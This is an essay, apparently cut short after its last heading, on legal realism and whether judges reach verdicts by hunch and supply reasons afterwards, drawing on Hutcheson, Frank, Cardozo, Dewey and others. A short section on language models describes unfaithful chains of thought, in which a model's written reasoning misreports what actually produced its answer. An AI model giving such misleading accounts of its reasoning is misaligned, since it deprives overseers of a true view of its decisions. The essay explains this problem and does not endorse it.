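# Do judges decide by hunch and find the reasons afterwards, and do language models?

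## Verdicts, opinions and the picture of judging that the realists attacked

A judge who decides a contested case usually produces a verdict and an opinion. The verdict is the outcome: the tenant stays, the conviction stands, the company pays. (Lawyers often keep the word for juries, but here it covers any outcome that a judge or a machine settles on.) The opinion is the text in which the judge states reasons for the verdict. Opinions are full of the word "because", which is ambiguous. A judge who writes that the tenant wins because the landlord gave no notice may be reporting what persuaded her, or she may be defending a result she had already chosen, perhaps on different grounds.

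American lawyers were already arguing in the 1880s about whether judges decide first and find their reasons afterwards. The best-known version of the argument comes from legal realism, a movement of the 1920s and 1930s whose members held that rules alone do not explain what courts decide. Two of them, the federal judge Joseph Hutcheson and the lawyer Jerome Frank, made the bluntest claim, that a judge feels the result and then looks for the rule. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom later replied that how a judge reaches a verdict does not determine whether the verdict is justified.

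### Why courts give reasons

Courts could announce results without giving reasons. In *Logical Method and Law*, the philosopher John Dewey (1924) retells an old story about a layman appointed to a post in India, where he would have to settle disputes. A lawyer friend told him to use his common sense, announce his decisions firmly, and "Never try to give reasons, for they will usually be wrong." The friend assumed that a person can be good at reaching verdicts and bad at explaining them.

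Courts mostly ignore that advice, for two reasons, according to Dewey. Stating reasons keeps a decision from looking like an arbitrary command, and it indicates how similar cases will be decided in the future. The second matters a great deal in common-law countries such as the United States, where earlier decisions guide or bind later ones. Dewey speculates that people might never have developed logic if nobody had ever had to account to others for a decision.

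Both purposes serve the losing party and later litigants. Neither requires an accurate record of how the judge reached her conclusion, so an opinion could serve both very well and still be a poor account of her thinking. Law teachers used to give their students a similar warning. *The Method of Law* (1950) recalls courts and instructors insisting that only the decision was authoritative and that the opinion was relatively unimportant, while students kept underlining opinions in red ink as if they were textbooks.

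The kind of court also matters. At trial, a judge or jury hears the witnesses, decides whom to believe and finds the facts, such as whether the light was red or a signature was forged. Appellate judges sit in panels and work from a written record, without hearing witnesses. They mostly accept the facts found at trial and usually decide whether the lower court got the law right. They also write most of the opinions that law students read.

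A judge's private sense of who ought to win can therefore affect trials and appeals differently. On appeal, it would have to work largely through the choice or reading of a rule, which any lawyer with a library can check. At trial, it can influence which facts the judge finds, and someone who wasn't in the room can't easily show that the judge was wrong to believe the bus driver. *Balanced Realism on Judging*, by the legal scholar Brian Tamanaha (2010), quotes William Hammond, a law school dean, who said in 1881 that a judge may write a beautiful essay on the law, but "the real grounds of decision lie concealed under the statement of facts".

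### Formalism, and whether anyone believed it

Formalism is the view that judges do, or should, reach verdicts by applying legal rules to facts and nothing else. The realists and their predecessors liked to present it as a syllogism, a short deductive argument with two premises and a conclusion:

- Rule: a traveler who crosses a railway without looking for trains cannot recover damages from the railway.
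- Facts: Smith crossed without looking, and a train hit him.
- Result: Smith cannot recover damages.

In this picture, neither Smith's charm nor the judge's feelings about railway companies affect the verdict. If judging really worked like this, the "because" in an opinion would not be puzzling, since the reasons would come before the verdict, produce it and fully justify it.

In the standard story, American lawyers held this view from the 1870s until the realists persuaded them otherwise. Tamanaha thinks the story is largely an invention. He traces it to Roscoe Pound, a legal scholar who in 1908 accused American courts of "mechanical jurisprudence" and who, he notes, relied heavily on German writers describing German law. American lawyers of the period described judging differently. Hammond, whom historians have counted among the formalists, said that the authorities cited in an opinion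 "perhaps have only been looked up after that decision was reached". Wilbur Larremore wrote in 1904 that courts do what they think just and "cite the nearest favorable previous decisions as pretexts". Around the turn of the century, Jabez Fox observed that when a court splits four to three, no one supposes that a judge has made an arithmetic mistake. In 1909, the constitutional scholar Edwin Corwin wrote that legal writers had largely abandoned the mechanical view.

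The label "formalist" is more recent still. Tamanaha found no law journal article before 1968 with "formalism" or "formalist" in its title, apart from one casual use that he sets aside. He found twenty-seven such articles from the 1980s and sixty-eight from the 1990s. On his account, left-leaning scholars of the 1970s, angry at the courts of their own day, came up with the name and most of the doctrine now attributed to the formalists.

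This is a strong case against the syllogism machine, but the realists' picture of formalism was partly accurate. Matthew Etchemendy (2021), in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, grants that the realists tended to attack caricatures, but finds real formalism in the two Harvard professors they most disliked. Joseph Beale held that judges discover law rather than make it, and that the law has no gaps. Christopher Columbus Langdell, dean of the law school from 1870 to 1895, wrote that a true lawyer can apply legal principles "with constant facility and certainty", and he thought printed books were the ultimate source of all legal knowledge. But Beale also thought the common law depended on what the legal profession accepted and changed as professional opinion changed, and Langdell changed his mind about points of doctrine. Still, these are recognizably formalist claims from people at the top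 of the profession.

Brian Leiter (2010), in *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism*, objects to Tamanaha on different grounds. He separates "Vulgar Formalism", the idea that judging is nothing but mechanical deduction, from a more serious position. It holds that the legitimate legal reasons in a case justify exactly one outcome, at least across some significant range of cases, and that a judge can reach that outcome without help from moral or political philosophy. A person can accept both claims and still admit that judges don't think in syllogisms. Leiter also notes that the late nineteenth century could still deserve the name "formalist age" if fewer leading lawyers said realist things then than in the 1920s and 1930s. That seems right, and quotations alone can't show what proportion of lawyers said such things. Tamanaha's quotations do show that respectable lawyers could say in print, decades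 before Hutcheson, that judges look up the law after deciding.

Vitalius Tumonis (2012), in *Legal Realism & Judicial Decision-Making*, argues that extreme formalism was never strong in America, but that formalism of some kind has been the central theory of judging in continental Europe, where judges work mainly from codes.

The extreme version of realism may be almost as hard to find. Scordato (2012) quotes the law professor Frederick Schauer's summary, in which rules are "vehicles of ex post legitimation of decisions reached without regard for the rules". Tumonis and Tamanaha both deny that most realists believed this. One judge told a reviewer in the Michigan Law Review's *Book Reviews* that he first made up his mind how a case ought to go, but he added, "I see if I can't get some legal ground to make it stick", which leaves open that even he sometimes can't. A realist therefore has to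 show more than that judges don't decide purely by syllogism, since hardly anyone said they did, and a judge who falls well short of that may still be moved mainly by rules.

### Holmes, Dewey and Cardozo

Three earlier writers supplied much of what the realists worked with, and none of them held the extreme view.

Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the most famous sentence. New York had limited bakery workers to ten hours a day and sixty a week, and in 1905 the Supreme Court struck the limit down by five votes to four. As Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) explain in their edition of *Lochner v. New York*, the justices of the period broadly agreed on the principle: a state could restrict contracts to protect health, safety or morals, but not merely to favor one group over another. The majority and the main dissent parted over whether bakers' hours were a genuine matter of health. Holmes, dissenting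 alone, accused the majority of deciding on an economic theory. "General propositions do not decide concrete cases," he wrote. What does decide them, he thought, is a judgment or intuition "more subtle than any articulate major premise." (The major premise is the rule in a syllogism.)

People who quote this tend to leave out the next sentence, in which Holmes says that his own general proposition, that a constitution does not embody any particular economic theory, will carry the Court "far toward the end" if it is accepted. He thought principles helped a great deal in deciding a case but could not settle it alone.

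Dewey separated two activities that the syllogism treats as one. In the first, which he calls the logic of search and inquiry, a person starts from a confused situation with at least two sides. She vaguely anticipates one or more conclusions and looks for principles and facts that would support one or help her choose. A lawyer does this openly, starting with the result the client wants and then looking for facts and precedents that fit. As the lawyer learns more law, different facts start to look important, and new facts send the lawyer back to different rules. Dewey admits that a lawyer is too committed to one side to be a model of good inquiry, but he uses the example to show that premises and conclusion take shape together.

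The logic of exposition starts after that, when the situation is settled and the task is to set out grounds for the result. Dewey thought courts were tempted at this stage to replace the reasoning "which has actually yielded the conclusion" with something that looks more rigorous. This comes close to accusing them of dishonesty, but the accusation is limited, because Dewey thought real reasoning had usually taken place. He put action from routine, instinct or "a blind 'hunch'" in a separate category, and said that even decisions of that sort can be reasonable, in the sense of turning out well, without being reasoned.

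Benjamin Cardozo was a judge on New York's highest court when he wrote *The Nature of the Judicial Process* (Cardozo, 1921). He begins by admitting that a judge who has decided a thousand cases will struggle to say how he does it. He thought a majority of the cases before his court "could not, with semblance of reason, be decided in any way but one". In a considerable further share, the rule is certain and only its application is in doubt. At a railway crossing, for example, everyone agrees that the traveler must look for trains, and the dispute is over whether something blocked the view. In the smaller group that remains, a judge could find respectable reasons for either side, and Cardozo says the judge is then making law.

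Cardozo places the judge's likes, dislikes, instincts and habits underneath all of this, working below consciousness. He quotes the French jurist Raymond Saleilles, who went further and wrote, "One wills at the beginning the result; one finds the principle afterwards". Cardozo calls that too sweeping, because it ignores how tightly the law confines the choice, but useful as a corrective to the ideal of a perfectly impersonal judge.

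Cardozo's testimony is limited evidence, because he gives no counts, only an appellate judge's impression of his docket. By his own account, introspection also does not reliably reveal the deepest forces he describes. His sorting of cases is still useful because it shows where the dispute has consequences. If the law really leaves only one defensible verdict, a competent hunch and a careful deduction will usually reach it. Whether the hunch or the reasoning comes first matters most in cases that could go either way.

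### The same puzzle in a language model

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, each depending on the text so far. Given the facts of a case and asked for a ruling, a model will often write out steps before its final answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. These steps look like an opinion, except that they come before the verdict on the page. But the model also does a great deal of numerical computation that never appears as text, and that computation may already favor one answer when the written steps begin. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a model rules for a tenant and writes only about the missing notice. If it rules for the landlord when the remark that the tenant is a pleasant young man is deleted, the original chain of thought was not faithful, even if it looked sensible.

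### Order, cause and quality

Arguments about judges, and lately about models, often treat three separate questions as one. The earlier example of the judge who wrote that the tenant wins because the landlord gave no notice illustrates them.

- Order: had she settled on the tenant before she had her reasons?
- Cause: did the missing notice produce the verdict? One way to find out is to ask what she would have done if the landlord had given notice, or if the tenant had been rude.
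- Quality: does a missing notice actually defeat the landlord's claim? A lawyer can answer this from the facts and the law, knowing nothing about the judge's mind.

Whether a judge worked out her reasons before her verdict is a separate question from whether those reasons caused it. The judge might read the file, feel at once that the eviction is wrong, and realize only an hour later that the missing notice was what had bothered her. The reason in her opinion is then the true cause, even though she found it after the verdict. Or she might list the arguments for each side before reaching her verdict, but the tenant's pleasant manner swayed her throughout. In that case her opinion misreports the cause, although her reasons came first. In both cases the point about notice may be good law.

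Rationalization, in the strict sense, means giving reasons after a verdict is settled that did not produce it. Calling a judge's reasons a rationalization is therefore a claim about both order and cause. Saleilles's remark, taken alone, is only about order. Larremore's word "pretexts" is a much more serious charge, that the stated reasons did not cause the verdict. Leiter's serious formalist claims that good legal reasons support a single outcome. That claim is about the quality of the reasons, so the formalist could keep it while accepting everything Saleilles said about order.

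## Hutcheson and Frank: the judge feels the result, then looks for the rule

Joseph Hutcheson had been a lawyer for eighteen years and a federal trial judge in Texas for eleven when he described to his colleagues how he decided hard cases. *The Judgment Intuitive* (Hutcheson, 1929), his law journal article, starts with a memory from his first years in practice. At the end of a difficult trial without a jury, a learned and able judge said that since modern prejudice kept him from deciding the case with his "little, small dice", he would take it away, brood over it and wait for his hunch. Hutcheson thought this was a poor joke. He had left university with what he calls a slot machine mind, believing that every set of facts belonged in some legal compartment and that the compartment supplied the answer. By 1929 he thought the judge had described good practice.

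The dice come from Rabelais, the sixteenth-century French comic writer. His Judge Bridlegoose carefully reads every paper in a lawsuit, puts the defendant's bags of documents at one end of a table and the plaintiff's at the other, and then throws dice. He uses large dice for easy cases and small ones for cases with many bags on both sides. When asked how he reaches his judgments, he says he does it just as the other judges do. Rabelais is mocking both the reading, which has no effect on the verdict, and the other judges, whose methods may be no better.

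Hutcheson adopts Bridlegoose's speech as his own confession, with one change. He decides cases with few bags of papers more or less offhand, by rule of thumb, but when there are many bags, and Bridlegoose would use the small dice, Hutcheson waits for a hunch. He is obviously enjoying himself, and the humor has probably obscured his point, because readers easily remember the dice and forget the bags. Reading the papers matters in his version, since the hunch comes out of it.

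### From the record to the hunch

For a hard case, his procedure runs like this:

1. He goes through everything: the briefs, the authorities, the record and the evidence on both sides.
2. He gives his imagination play and broods over the case.
3. He waits for the hunch, a flash of feeling about the right result, which he compares to an electric spark jumping the gap between question and decision.
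4. With the result in hand, he reviews the legal categories and concepts that might apply, directly or by analogy, and picks one that will support it.

Hutcheson thinks lawyers work in the same way, except that a lawyer already knows which side has to win and ignores any hunch that leads elsewhere. The judge has "a roving commission to find the just solution" and follows the hunch wherever it goes. Hutcheson strictly separates the verdict from the opinion, which he calls an apologia and an effusion.

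Hutcheson illustrates this with two kinds of case. The first is a patent trial. The law protected inventions but not improvements that any skilled mechanic would make, and nobody had found a reliable way to tell them apart. One side called the device an invention of the highest order, and the other called it a routine mechanical advance. Hutcheson announced from the bench that he would read everything and then give his mind a chance to "hunch it out". He expected to feel an answering flash if the device had a flash of invention in it, and otherwise to plod along and find only mechanics. He got the flash, ruled that the device was an invention and the patent had been infringed, and wrote an opinion so full of legal language that both sides accepted the result. The verdict satisfied one of the lawyers, a "huncher" himself, and the reasoning satisfied the other.

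This is thin evidence for hunches. Two lawyers can give up a fight over a device even if it was never an invention, and Hutcheson doesn't mention any feature of it that set off his flash. Roberts, a treatise writer, had complained that one Supreme Court ruling on a patent amounted to a confession of doubt and a guess, and then proposed deciding such cases by purely objective criteria. Hutcheson answers that judges who have heard one expert swear that a device took genius and the next swear that it took only drudgery know they can't rely on any such criteria.

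Ship collision cases gave Hutcheson a better illustration. The judge finds the facts in these cases, and each crew swears "in true seagoing fashion" for its own vessel. Counting witnesses doesn't help, and watching them doesn't help much. After eleven years, Hutcheson was sure that the shrewdest liars often make the most plausible witnesses, while honest people often do badly. So he reconciles what testimony he can and finds where the stories really conflict. Then he replays the collision in his head, placing each person where their own testimony puts them, and watches for gaps. If the first run fails, he plays it again. Eventually he gets a hunch about how things must have stood, rearranges the scene to fit, and the whole sequence works.

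These are rather different mental acts, though Hutcheson doesn't say so. In the collision case the hunch is a hypothesis, which the judge tests by replaying the scene. If a ship in the replay turns before anyone could have seen the other one, the judge can tell that the hypothesis has failed. If the testimony fits the reconstruction, she can honestly give that as her reason, because it is what convinced her, and her opinion isn't a rationalization. In the patent case the judge has no such test for the feeling, so it is hard to see what an honest opinion would contain beyond a report that the judge felt something.

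### Radin's account and Hutcheson's approval

Hutcheson relies on a 1925 article by the legal scholar Max Radin. In Hutcheson's summary, Radin's judge hears the case, decides how it ought to come out, and then searches for a legal category that fits. Radin describes this as working backward from a desirable conclusion to one or another of a stock of premises. A result seems desirable to the judge when his training, experience and general point of view lead him to see it as the legal consequence that ought to follow from the facts. After reaching that result, he struggles to state reasons that will "pass muster".

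Radin's account could easily mean something milder than Hutcheson's conclusion that the judge decides "by feeling, and not by judgment." Even in Hutcheson's paraphrase, the judge "feels or thinks" that a result is desirable, drawing on a lawyer's trained sense of what usually follows from facts of that sort. Such a judge knows a good deal of law before reaching a verdict, and that law may influence his decision all along, even if he hasn't yet picked the rule he will cite.

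Hutcheson approves of judges choosing categories to produce the result they think proper, while Radin, at least in this summary, only describes it. Hutcheson writes that it is true and that "it ought to be true". He argues that reasoning about practical matters gets nowhere without some impulse behind it. An advocate works hard to find precedents because he wants his client to win. A judge can't want either party to win, so she has to become an advocate for the right solution, and without that drive she would write worthless opinions in difficult cases. This is a decent argument that judges have to care about reaching the right answer, but it doesn't show that a strong feeling about which answer is right tends to be correct, which Hutcheson also needs to show.

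Hutcheson supports his claim mostly by analogy. He says that Newton got from a falling apple to the moon by prepared imagination, and that mathematicians and good detectives also follow hunches. But a physicist's hunch has to be confirmed by calculation and experiment before anyone accepts it, and Hutcheson's hunch in the patent case met no comparable test.

Hutcheson thinks precedent limits the judge at the last step, which readers who take him to mean that anything goes tend to miss. A judge may be arbitrary but cannot appear so. She has to find a category that supports her result at least "semblably", meaning to all appearances, or she will feel uncomfortable. Sometimes she almost has to invent one, but she can't quite do so, because a new category has to fit among older, related ones. How much this limits her is less clear, since Hutcheson never says that a judge who can't find a respectable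 category should give up the hunch. He says she should decide difficult cases only when she has the feeling, whether or not her reasons will pass. He had known judges with excellent judgment and dull opinions, whom higher courts hardly ever affirmed for the reasons they gave.

### Frank: backward from the conclusion

Jerome Frank was a practicing lawyer with about ten years of trial work behind him when he took up Hutcheson's confession in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930). He quotes it at length and calls it approximately correct for all judges. His own argument draws on psychology. Psychologists, he says, have found that people seldom start from a premise and work out a conclusion. They start with a conclusion, more or less vaguely formed, and look for premises to support it, much as a detective-story writer does. Putting on a robe doesn't change how a person thinks, he concludes, so judges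 must usually do the same.

Frank adds a safeguard that Hutcheson leaves out. A person who can't find acceptable premises for a conclusion will reject it and look for another, unless he is "arbitrary or mad". Frank also thinks that taking Hutcheson literally would reduce legal rules to window dressing. He says rules are partly that, but they also suggest hunches and help the judge check them, and he is confident that Hutcheson would agree.

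His best evidence is a comparison of state courts by a law professor named Tulin, which doesn't depend on any judge's account of himself. The courts had to decide whether a drunk driver who speeds recklessly and badly injures someone has committed assault with intent to kill or only reckless driving. Courts in some states, such as Iowa, held that assault with intent to kill requires an actual purpose to cause death. Courts in others, such as Georgia, held that extreme recklessness was enough. Tulin found that this stated disagreement about intent matched a difference in the penalties for reckless driving. Iowa's statute allowed a stiff sentence and Georgia's only a mild one, so a Georgia court that wanted to punish the driver severely had to call his act an assault. In effect, the two groups of states were giving drunk drivers about the same punishment for differently named crimes.

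This is good evidence that courts sometimes read a rule in whatever way gives the result they want, but it does little to support Frank's further claim that results depend on the judge's personality. Courts in several states seem to have shared a view about how severely to punish drunk drivers, and anyone who knew the penalties could have guessed how each court would read its statute.

### The judge's personality

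If verdicts come from hunches, Frank argues, then whatever produces the hunches makes the law. Rules are one influence, and other writers had added the judge's political, economic and moral prejudices. Frank thought these categories too crude, because private likes and dislikes cut across them. A judge may have old reactions, good or bad, to blonde women, men with beards, Southerners, plumbers or ministers. A witness's cough may bring back a painful memory, so that the judge hears or remembers the testimony differently, or gives it less weight. All this can happen well before the judge has any hunch about the case as a whole.

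Frank cited a survey of the New York City magistrates' courts from 1914 to 1916, which covered thousands of minor criminal cases. One magistrate discharged only one of 546 people charged with intoxication, while another found 531 of 673 (79 percent) not guilty. In disorderly conduct cases, one magistrate discharged 18 percent and another 54 percent. In vagrancy cases, discharge rates ranged from 4.5 to 79 percent. Sentences also varied. One magistrate fined 84 percent of the people he convicted and suspended sentence for 7 percent, while another fined 34 percent and suspended sentence for 59 percent. The courts stopped publishing these comparisons because they were so embarrassing.

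Differences this large are hard to explain by the rules, since all the magistrates applied the same ones. Some of the gap could come from magistrates seeing different defendants, and Frank doesn't show that the caseloads were alike. Even if they were, the gap could reflect stable preferences. A magistrate who lets almost every drunk go home may simply disapprove of punishing drunkenness, and a lawyer who has watched him for a week can predict what he'll do next. Political scientists later built statistical models of judges' votes on roughly that sort of preference. The coughs and beards Frank mentions are a different kind of cause, and we can't tell from the magistrates' figures which kind was at work.

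Frank also tries to explain why lawyers resist this view. In his account, small children depend on a father who seems to know everything and to make the world safe. Adults lose that father and look for substitutes, and the law's air of authority makes it a good one. So lawyers keep believing in a legal certainty that courts have never supplied. Frank borrows from Freud and from the child psychologist Jean Piaget, who had found that young children can't recall how they reached an answer and make up the reasoning when asked.

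Critics enjoyed this part of the book most, and they often got it wrong. Frank was explaining the wish for certainty, and he used other arguments to show that the law was uncertain. He called his explanation partial, listed fourteen others, and limited it to societies where fathers play a disciplinary role. These qualifications make it hard to think of an observation that would count against it. His account of judging does not depend on the explanation about fathers.

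### The judge as a witness

Frank's strongest argument is that the judge has to decide what the facts are, while the usual theory assumes she is given them and then applies rules to them. She wasn't present at the event and has only the word of people who say they were, and who may contradict each other. In Frank's phrase, she is a witness of the witnesses, with the same weaknesses as any other witness.

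He illustrates these weaknesses with an experiment by the Berlin criminologist Franz von Liszt. During a seminar, two students acted out a rehearsed quarrel in which one drew a revolver and it went off in the struggle. Von Liszt then had students write down or testify to what had happened, some at once and others a day or a week later, and scored their accounts against the script. In the best account 26 percent of the statements were wrong, and in the worst 80 percent. Some students attributed words to bystanders who had said nothing. A judge watches a courtroom with more warning than those students had, so the percentages don't carry over, but Frank fairly asks why anyone should assume that judges don't make such errors.

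Frank (1931), in *Are Judges Human?*, adds a case in which the judges didn't watch the witnesses testify. In *United States v. Shipp*, the Supreme Court had to decide whether a sheriff had helped a mob lynch his prisoner. A commissioner took the testimony and gave all eight justices the same written record, without comment. They agreed about the law, but five thought the only possible conclusion was that the sheriff had in effect aided the mob, while the other three thought there was "not one particle of evidence" that he had joined a conspiracy.

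The law professor John Dickinson had defended the rules against this sort of skepticism. He argued that if the law requires two witnesses to a will and only one has signed, the rule decides the case, whatever the judge's temperament. He added that such cases rarely reach court because the rule is so clear. Frank replies with the example of a landlord whose lease ends on January 2, 1932, and who wants the tenant, Johnson, out that day. The law of leases is clear, but Johnson may testify that he had an option to renew, that the landlord promised him another year, or that the written date was a mistake. He may be lying, or his witnesses may have honestly misremembered. The judge must decide whom to believe, and the law of leases doesn't settle that. The same problem could arise with Dickinson's will if someone claimed that a signature was forged.

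Frank thinks clear rules may even help liars, because a witness can learn from them exactly what to remember. He tells a story about a judge who announced that, under certain Missouri decisions, the plaintiff would win a house if her late father had promised it to her in return for coming to live with him. When the judge recalled the plaintiff's maid to repeat what she had heard, she testified that the father had said, "In the light of these Missouri decisions, daughter", citing the same cases the judge had just mentioned.

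Frank concludes from this that every future lawsuit is a gamble, whether it is about a lease or a careless driver. That goes too far. Johnson could invent an option to renew, but he would need evidence for it, and a landlord with a clear lease still has better odds than a landlord without one. Frank has a stronger case against Dickinson, who asserted that questions of fact don't arise in most cases under definite rules, though neither he nor anyone else had counted. Frank admits elsewhere in the article that "no one knows what the truth is" on the related question of how often judges bend the facts.

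### Two formulas

By 1948 Frank was a judge himself, on a federal appeals court. Frank (1948), in *Say It with Music*, writes the conventional theory as a formula:

R × F = D

R is the legal rule, F the facts and D the decision, and the multiplication sign means only that R and F combine. If the theory were true, anyone could check a judge's decision by finding out which rule she used and what the facts were, then seeing whether the decision follows. Frank thinks the problem starts with F. The judge decides on the basis of her own reaction to the witnesses' reactions to events, so he rewrites F as SF, for subjective facts. Nobody else can inspect the judge's reaction, not even an appeals court.

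Then he objects to the idea that rule and facts are separate ingredients. A trial judge experiences the case whole, as a listener hears a melody before picking out notes. (He takes the comparison from Gestalt psychology, which studied perception in terms of whole patterns.) In one of his examples, a judge expects a certain version of a rule to govern the case, so she pays close attention to the witnesses who matter under that version. Later she decides that she had the rule wrong. Other witnesses now matter, and she can't clearly remember how they looked or sounded. Her mistake about the law has led her to a wrong finding of fact, and neither she nor anyone else can tell.

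For readers who like "mathematical-looking formulas", Frank offers a replacement:

S × P = D

S now stands for all the stimuli that affect the judge, including the rule, the lawyers' arguments and the witness's squint, and P stands for her personality. Frank immediately adds that this scheme is too obviously inadequate to need discussion, and he had written in 1932 that anyone who took S and P apart would find a horde of conflicting stimuli and a mass of factors that nobody can ascertain. People who quote the formula as Frank's theory of judging rarely mention this. Frank was right about the inadequacy. The old formula implies that two judges with the same rule and the same facts should reach the same decision, but S × P = D is compatible with any decision, because one can always say that the judge's personality and the stimuli produced it. Frank devoted a chapter of *Courts on trial* (1949)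 to the theme of trial decisions as wholes.

The 1948 article also contains the clearest case of rationalization in any of these writings. As a young lawyer, Frank spent a week in a trial before an able judge who ruled against him on every doubtful point of evidence. Weeks later the judge decided for Frank's client, with strong findings of fact. A year after that, the judge explained that he had decided on the first day that the client was a hard-working woman who shouldn't lose her property to a rich plaintiff. He thought the plaintiff's legal rule was correct but unjust, and told Frank, "So I decided to lick him on the facts." By ruling for the plaintiff on the evidence, he had left the plaintiff nothing to appeal. The stated findings had no part in producing the verdict, but a reader of the judgment could not have known that. Frank doubts that many judges do this deliberately and thinks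 they more often do it without quite noticing.

Even so, he wanted judges to write findings of fact. He argues that logic can still have value when it follows a hunch, because a person can act without reflection and later give entirely good reasons. A judge who writes the facts down also sometimes finds that she can't justify the decision she intended.

### What Frank took back

In a preface to the 1949 printing of *Law and the Modern Mind*, Frank went through his mistakes. He had defined the law, for any particular person and set of facts, as a court's decision about them, and said that until a court decides there are only lawyers' guesses. Paul quotes the definition in full in *Jerome Frank's Attack on the "Myth" of Legal Certainty*. Frank now called it a serious blunder, because there were already a dozen defensible definitions and adding another had started a pointless quarrel about a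 word. He also regretted the label "legal realism", because it led critics to treat a number of quarrelsome individuals as a school. He admitted he had been unfair to Aristotle and the medieval scholastics.

More important for the argument about hunches, Frank said he should have stressed that his chapters on judging were about trial courts, especially cases with conflicting oral testimony. He divided the skeptics accordingly. "Rule skeptics", such as the law professor Karl Llewellyn, thought the rules in opinions were unreliable guides and looked, mostly in appeals courts, for the real regularities behind them. "Fact skeptics", such as Frank himself, thought no set of rules, official or real, would make most trials predictable, because no one can foresee whom a judge or jury will believe. Frank kept all his claims about personality and testimony.

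### Skill or make-up

Frank treated Hutcheson as an ally. In *Are Judges Human?* he puts them both among the writers who had little hope of reducing the personal element in judging, and he attributes this to their experience in trial courts. They agreed that the judge reaches the result first and finds the legal category afterwards, but they differed on where the hunch comes from.

Hutcheson treats the hunch as a skill. It belongs to people who have tried many cases and comes only after hard study, and he wanted law schools to look for ways of developing it. If he is right, two good judges given the same record should often have the same hunch. For Frank, a hunch is mostly the product of an individual life, including "intimate experiences" that no biographer would find, so two good judges may well disagree because they took different things from the same witness. Frank also tells judges to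 be suspicious of the feeling, which Hutcheson tells them to trust. In a 1943 judicial opinion, Frank wrote that a conscientious judge should cancel the effect of her biases by learning what they are.

### How good is the evidence?

Much of the case for hunches rests on judges' reports about themselves. Hutcheson gave one such report. James Kent, a celebrated American judge of the early nineteenth century, gave another in a private letter that Frank quotes. Kent wrote that he mastered the facts, saw what justice required, and only then searched the authorities, where he "almost always found principles" that suited his view. These admissions carry some weight because judges had professional reasons not to make them. One judge quoted by Hutcheson said he would be stoned in the street if people knew that he listened to everything and then waited until he "felt" one way or the other.

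But a person can be candid about his own mind and still be wrong. Hutcheson says that once he has decided, the path to the decision often becomes "wholly lost to view". If so, he can report that a conviction arrived suddenly, but he can't rule out that legal reasoning produced it. Cardozo, whom he quotes on this point, thought that the judge who feared stoning had left out the preparation and the brooding, or no longer connected them with the feeling that followed.

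Frank's position is even more awkward. He says that only the judge, or a psychologist very close to her, could discover the deepest influences on her, and he hopes that judges will some day publish detailed autobiographies. By 1949 he was describing some of these biases as ones "of which no one can be aware". A judge can't cancel a bias of that kind by examining herself, and outsiders can't measure it. Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner complain in *The Behavior of Federal Judges* that the realists, notably Frank, offered conjectures about judicial psychology without a worked-out model or the data to test one. The New York magistrates and the *Shipp* case are data of a sort, but they show only that judges differ, without showing why.

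Another objection came from Felix Cohen, a lawyer and philosopher inside the movement. His *Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach* (1935) argued that the hunch theory exaggerates the personal and accidental side of judging and so hides social causes that anyone could study and predict. He thought that courts behave with a great deal of regularity and that law is not a product of "judicial bellyaches". Tulin's drunk-driving cases support him, because it would be a strange coincidence for Georgia and Iowa to end up with similar sentences if every verdict came from a private reaction.

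Llewellyn's objection was related but put more weight on the profession. He doubted the official story about rules. Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The New Legal Realism*, recall that he tried to show that the standard maxims for reading statutes come in opposing pairs, so a lawyer can answer each one with another. They add that Frank, rather than Llewellyn, probably put the most emphasis on the judge's personality. Llewellyn thought Frank had underrated what judges have in common. They went through similar schools, practiced the same profession and inherited the same ideas of how a judge behaves. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), he listed the things that steady an appeals court, including legal training, accepted ways of handling precedent, a record fixed by the trial court, issues the lawyers have already narrowed, and the duty to publish an opinion.

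In the 1949 preface, Frank replies that a shared education doesn't affect a judge's private reaction to a nervous witness, and doesn't affect jurors at all. That is a good answer for trials, but Frank concedes most of Llewellyn's point about appeals, where he agreed that able lawyers can usually predict the outcome. In *Cardozo and the Upper-Court Myth*, he estimates that litigants appeal probably no more than 6 percent of decisions a year. So the two men were largely describing different courts, and Frank could fairly say that trial courts were the ones most litigants would see.

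Leiter sorts the realists by this disagreement. One group, which includes Llewellyn and Cohen, explained verdicts by social forces acting on judges in general. The other, which includes Frank and Hutcheson, explained them by the idiosyncrasies of individual judges. He considers the first group more typical and more defensible. Frank fits the second group very well, but Hutcheson fits it less well, because a hunch that comes from training and long experience could be as regular and predictable as anything Llewellyn described.

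Later psychology supports Hutcheson's idea better than it supports his metaphors. Herbert Simon, who studied chess players, explained expert intuition as recognition. In his account, a master sees a good move at a glance because the position resembles many she has met, even if she can't say which. On this view, a judge's hunch may be a fast and partly unconscious use of what she learned from earlier cases. It can draw on a lot of law without looking like a deduction, and her later search for a category may be an attempt to put what she recognized into words.

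Recognition can also be wrong, and it feels much the same when it is. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust only where a situation offers regular cues and the expert has had a chance to learn them, which usually takes prompt feedback. Judges get some feedback on their reading of the law, since a higher court can reverse them and say why, but very little on their reading of witnesses. A judge who believes the wrong sailor will seldom hear of it, and an appeals court with a transcript usually can't correct her. She may grow more confident every year without becoming more accurate. Hutcheson was certain, after eleven years, that shrewd liars often make the most plausible witnesses, but he doesn't say how he learned which witnesses had lied.

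## The attitudinal model: votes follow policy preferences

Frank thought that outsiders could learn little about the deepest influences on a judge. Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, two American political scientists, thought that outsiders could learn the main influence on US Supreme Court justices from newspapers. *The Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model Revisited* (Segal and Spaeth, 2002) restates the attitudinal model, which they first set out in a 1993 book. Under this model, a justice's votes follow from the facts of the case and the justice's policy preferences. In their chapter *Models of Decision Making*, they write that William Rehnquist votes as he does "because he is extremely conservative" and that Thurgood Marshall voted as he did "because he was extremely liberal".

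The chapter traces the model to the legal realists and names Llewellyn and Frank as their leaders. But Segal and Spaeth claim much less than Frank did. They try to explain which side the justices of one court vote for, and they don't claim that the model fully explains lower courts or everything else the justices do.

### Why the justices can vote as they like

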